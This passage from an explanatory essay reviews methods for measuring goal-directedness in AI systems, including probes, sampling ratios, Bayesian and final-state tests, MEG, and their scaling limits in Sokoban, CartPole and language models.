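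Rajcic and Søgaard support the second step with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is odd, because the weights of a linear classifier determine the line it draws between two classes, so tasks that need clearly different lines should produce different weights. Perhaps one line worked for both tasks, or the random starting weights hid the difference. The Sokoban results show that a probe can find plans in a particular network, but not that one probe would work on networks of every design.

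The first step is harder to reject, but those who define goal-directedness relative to an observer can accept it. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, and we can still measure it. Similarly, once observers agree on the environment, the starting states, the class of goals and the rival explanation, they should all calculate the same score. The sampling ratios of (go, go) under state rewards and transition rewards differ, but they don't conflict, because each is relative to a different class of goals. The comparison with speed is limited, though, because physics has a rule for converting speeds between frames, and no such rule converts scores between classes of goals.

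Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions clearly and keep to suitable settings, so the remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. They would rather observe systems in realistic multi-agent simulations and look for features such as persistence. But someone still has to choose the simulated situations and decide what counts as persistence. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that simulations may become outdated as people find new uses for AI.

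### Larger environments

Most of these calculations become impractical as the number of states grows, for different reasons.

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Final-state test | The policy's choice and the available moves in every state |
| Bayesian test | The observed actions, and the best actions for each candidate goal in the states visited |
| MEG | The expected utility of other policies in the same environment |
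| Sampling ratio | The policy's action in every state, and optimal policies for many random rewards |
| Probes | The network's activations, and examples with known labels |

An open 8-by-8 Sokoban board with four boxes has about 38 million arrangements of the boxes and the agent. The Bayesian test and probes can work with a sample of these, but the final-state test and the exact sampling ratio can't, because a single unobserved choice may determine whether a policy's choices contradict each other or whether the policy is optimal for a given reward.

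The state in CartPole is four continuous quantities: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation speed. Xu couldn't list the policy's action in every state, so the classifier used the structure of the policy network instead. This didn't solve the problem that sparse and dense random rewards look the same in CartPole.

Dividing each of the four quantities into ten intervals would give 10,000 cells, and halving their width would multiply that number by 16. Cell size could also change the verdict. Suppose a policy balances the pole with small pushes to the left and right. With large cells, the system stays in one cell, which looks like a self-loop, while with small cells it alternates between cells, as (go, go) does. The classifiers for small MDPs relied heavily on self-loops, so they might rate the same behaviour differently only because of the cell size. Drawing smooth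 random rewards, which give similar values to similar states, would avoid the need for cells, but the tester would then have to choose how smooth the rewards should be.

Results from toy environments vary in how well they carry over to large models. A two-state counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, so a method that can't distinguish a reward from its negative there has no general guarantee of doing so in a language model. Measured results, such as the link between self-loops and low ratings, depend on the environments that produced them. The Sokoban findings fall between these two cases. They show that training without an explicit model can produce a planner, but the plans were easy to find partly because the network's activations are laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but they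 say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

A language model's activations have no such layout, and it has too many possible inputs to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Any behavioural test covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and what it implies about the rest depends on how the model generalises.
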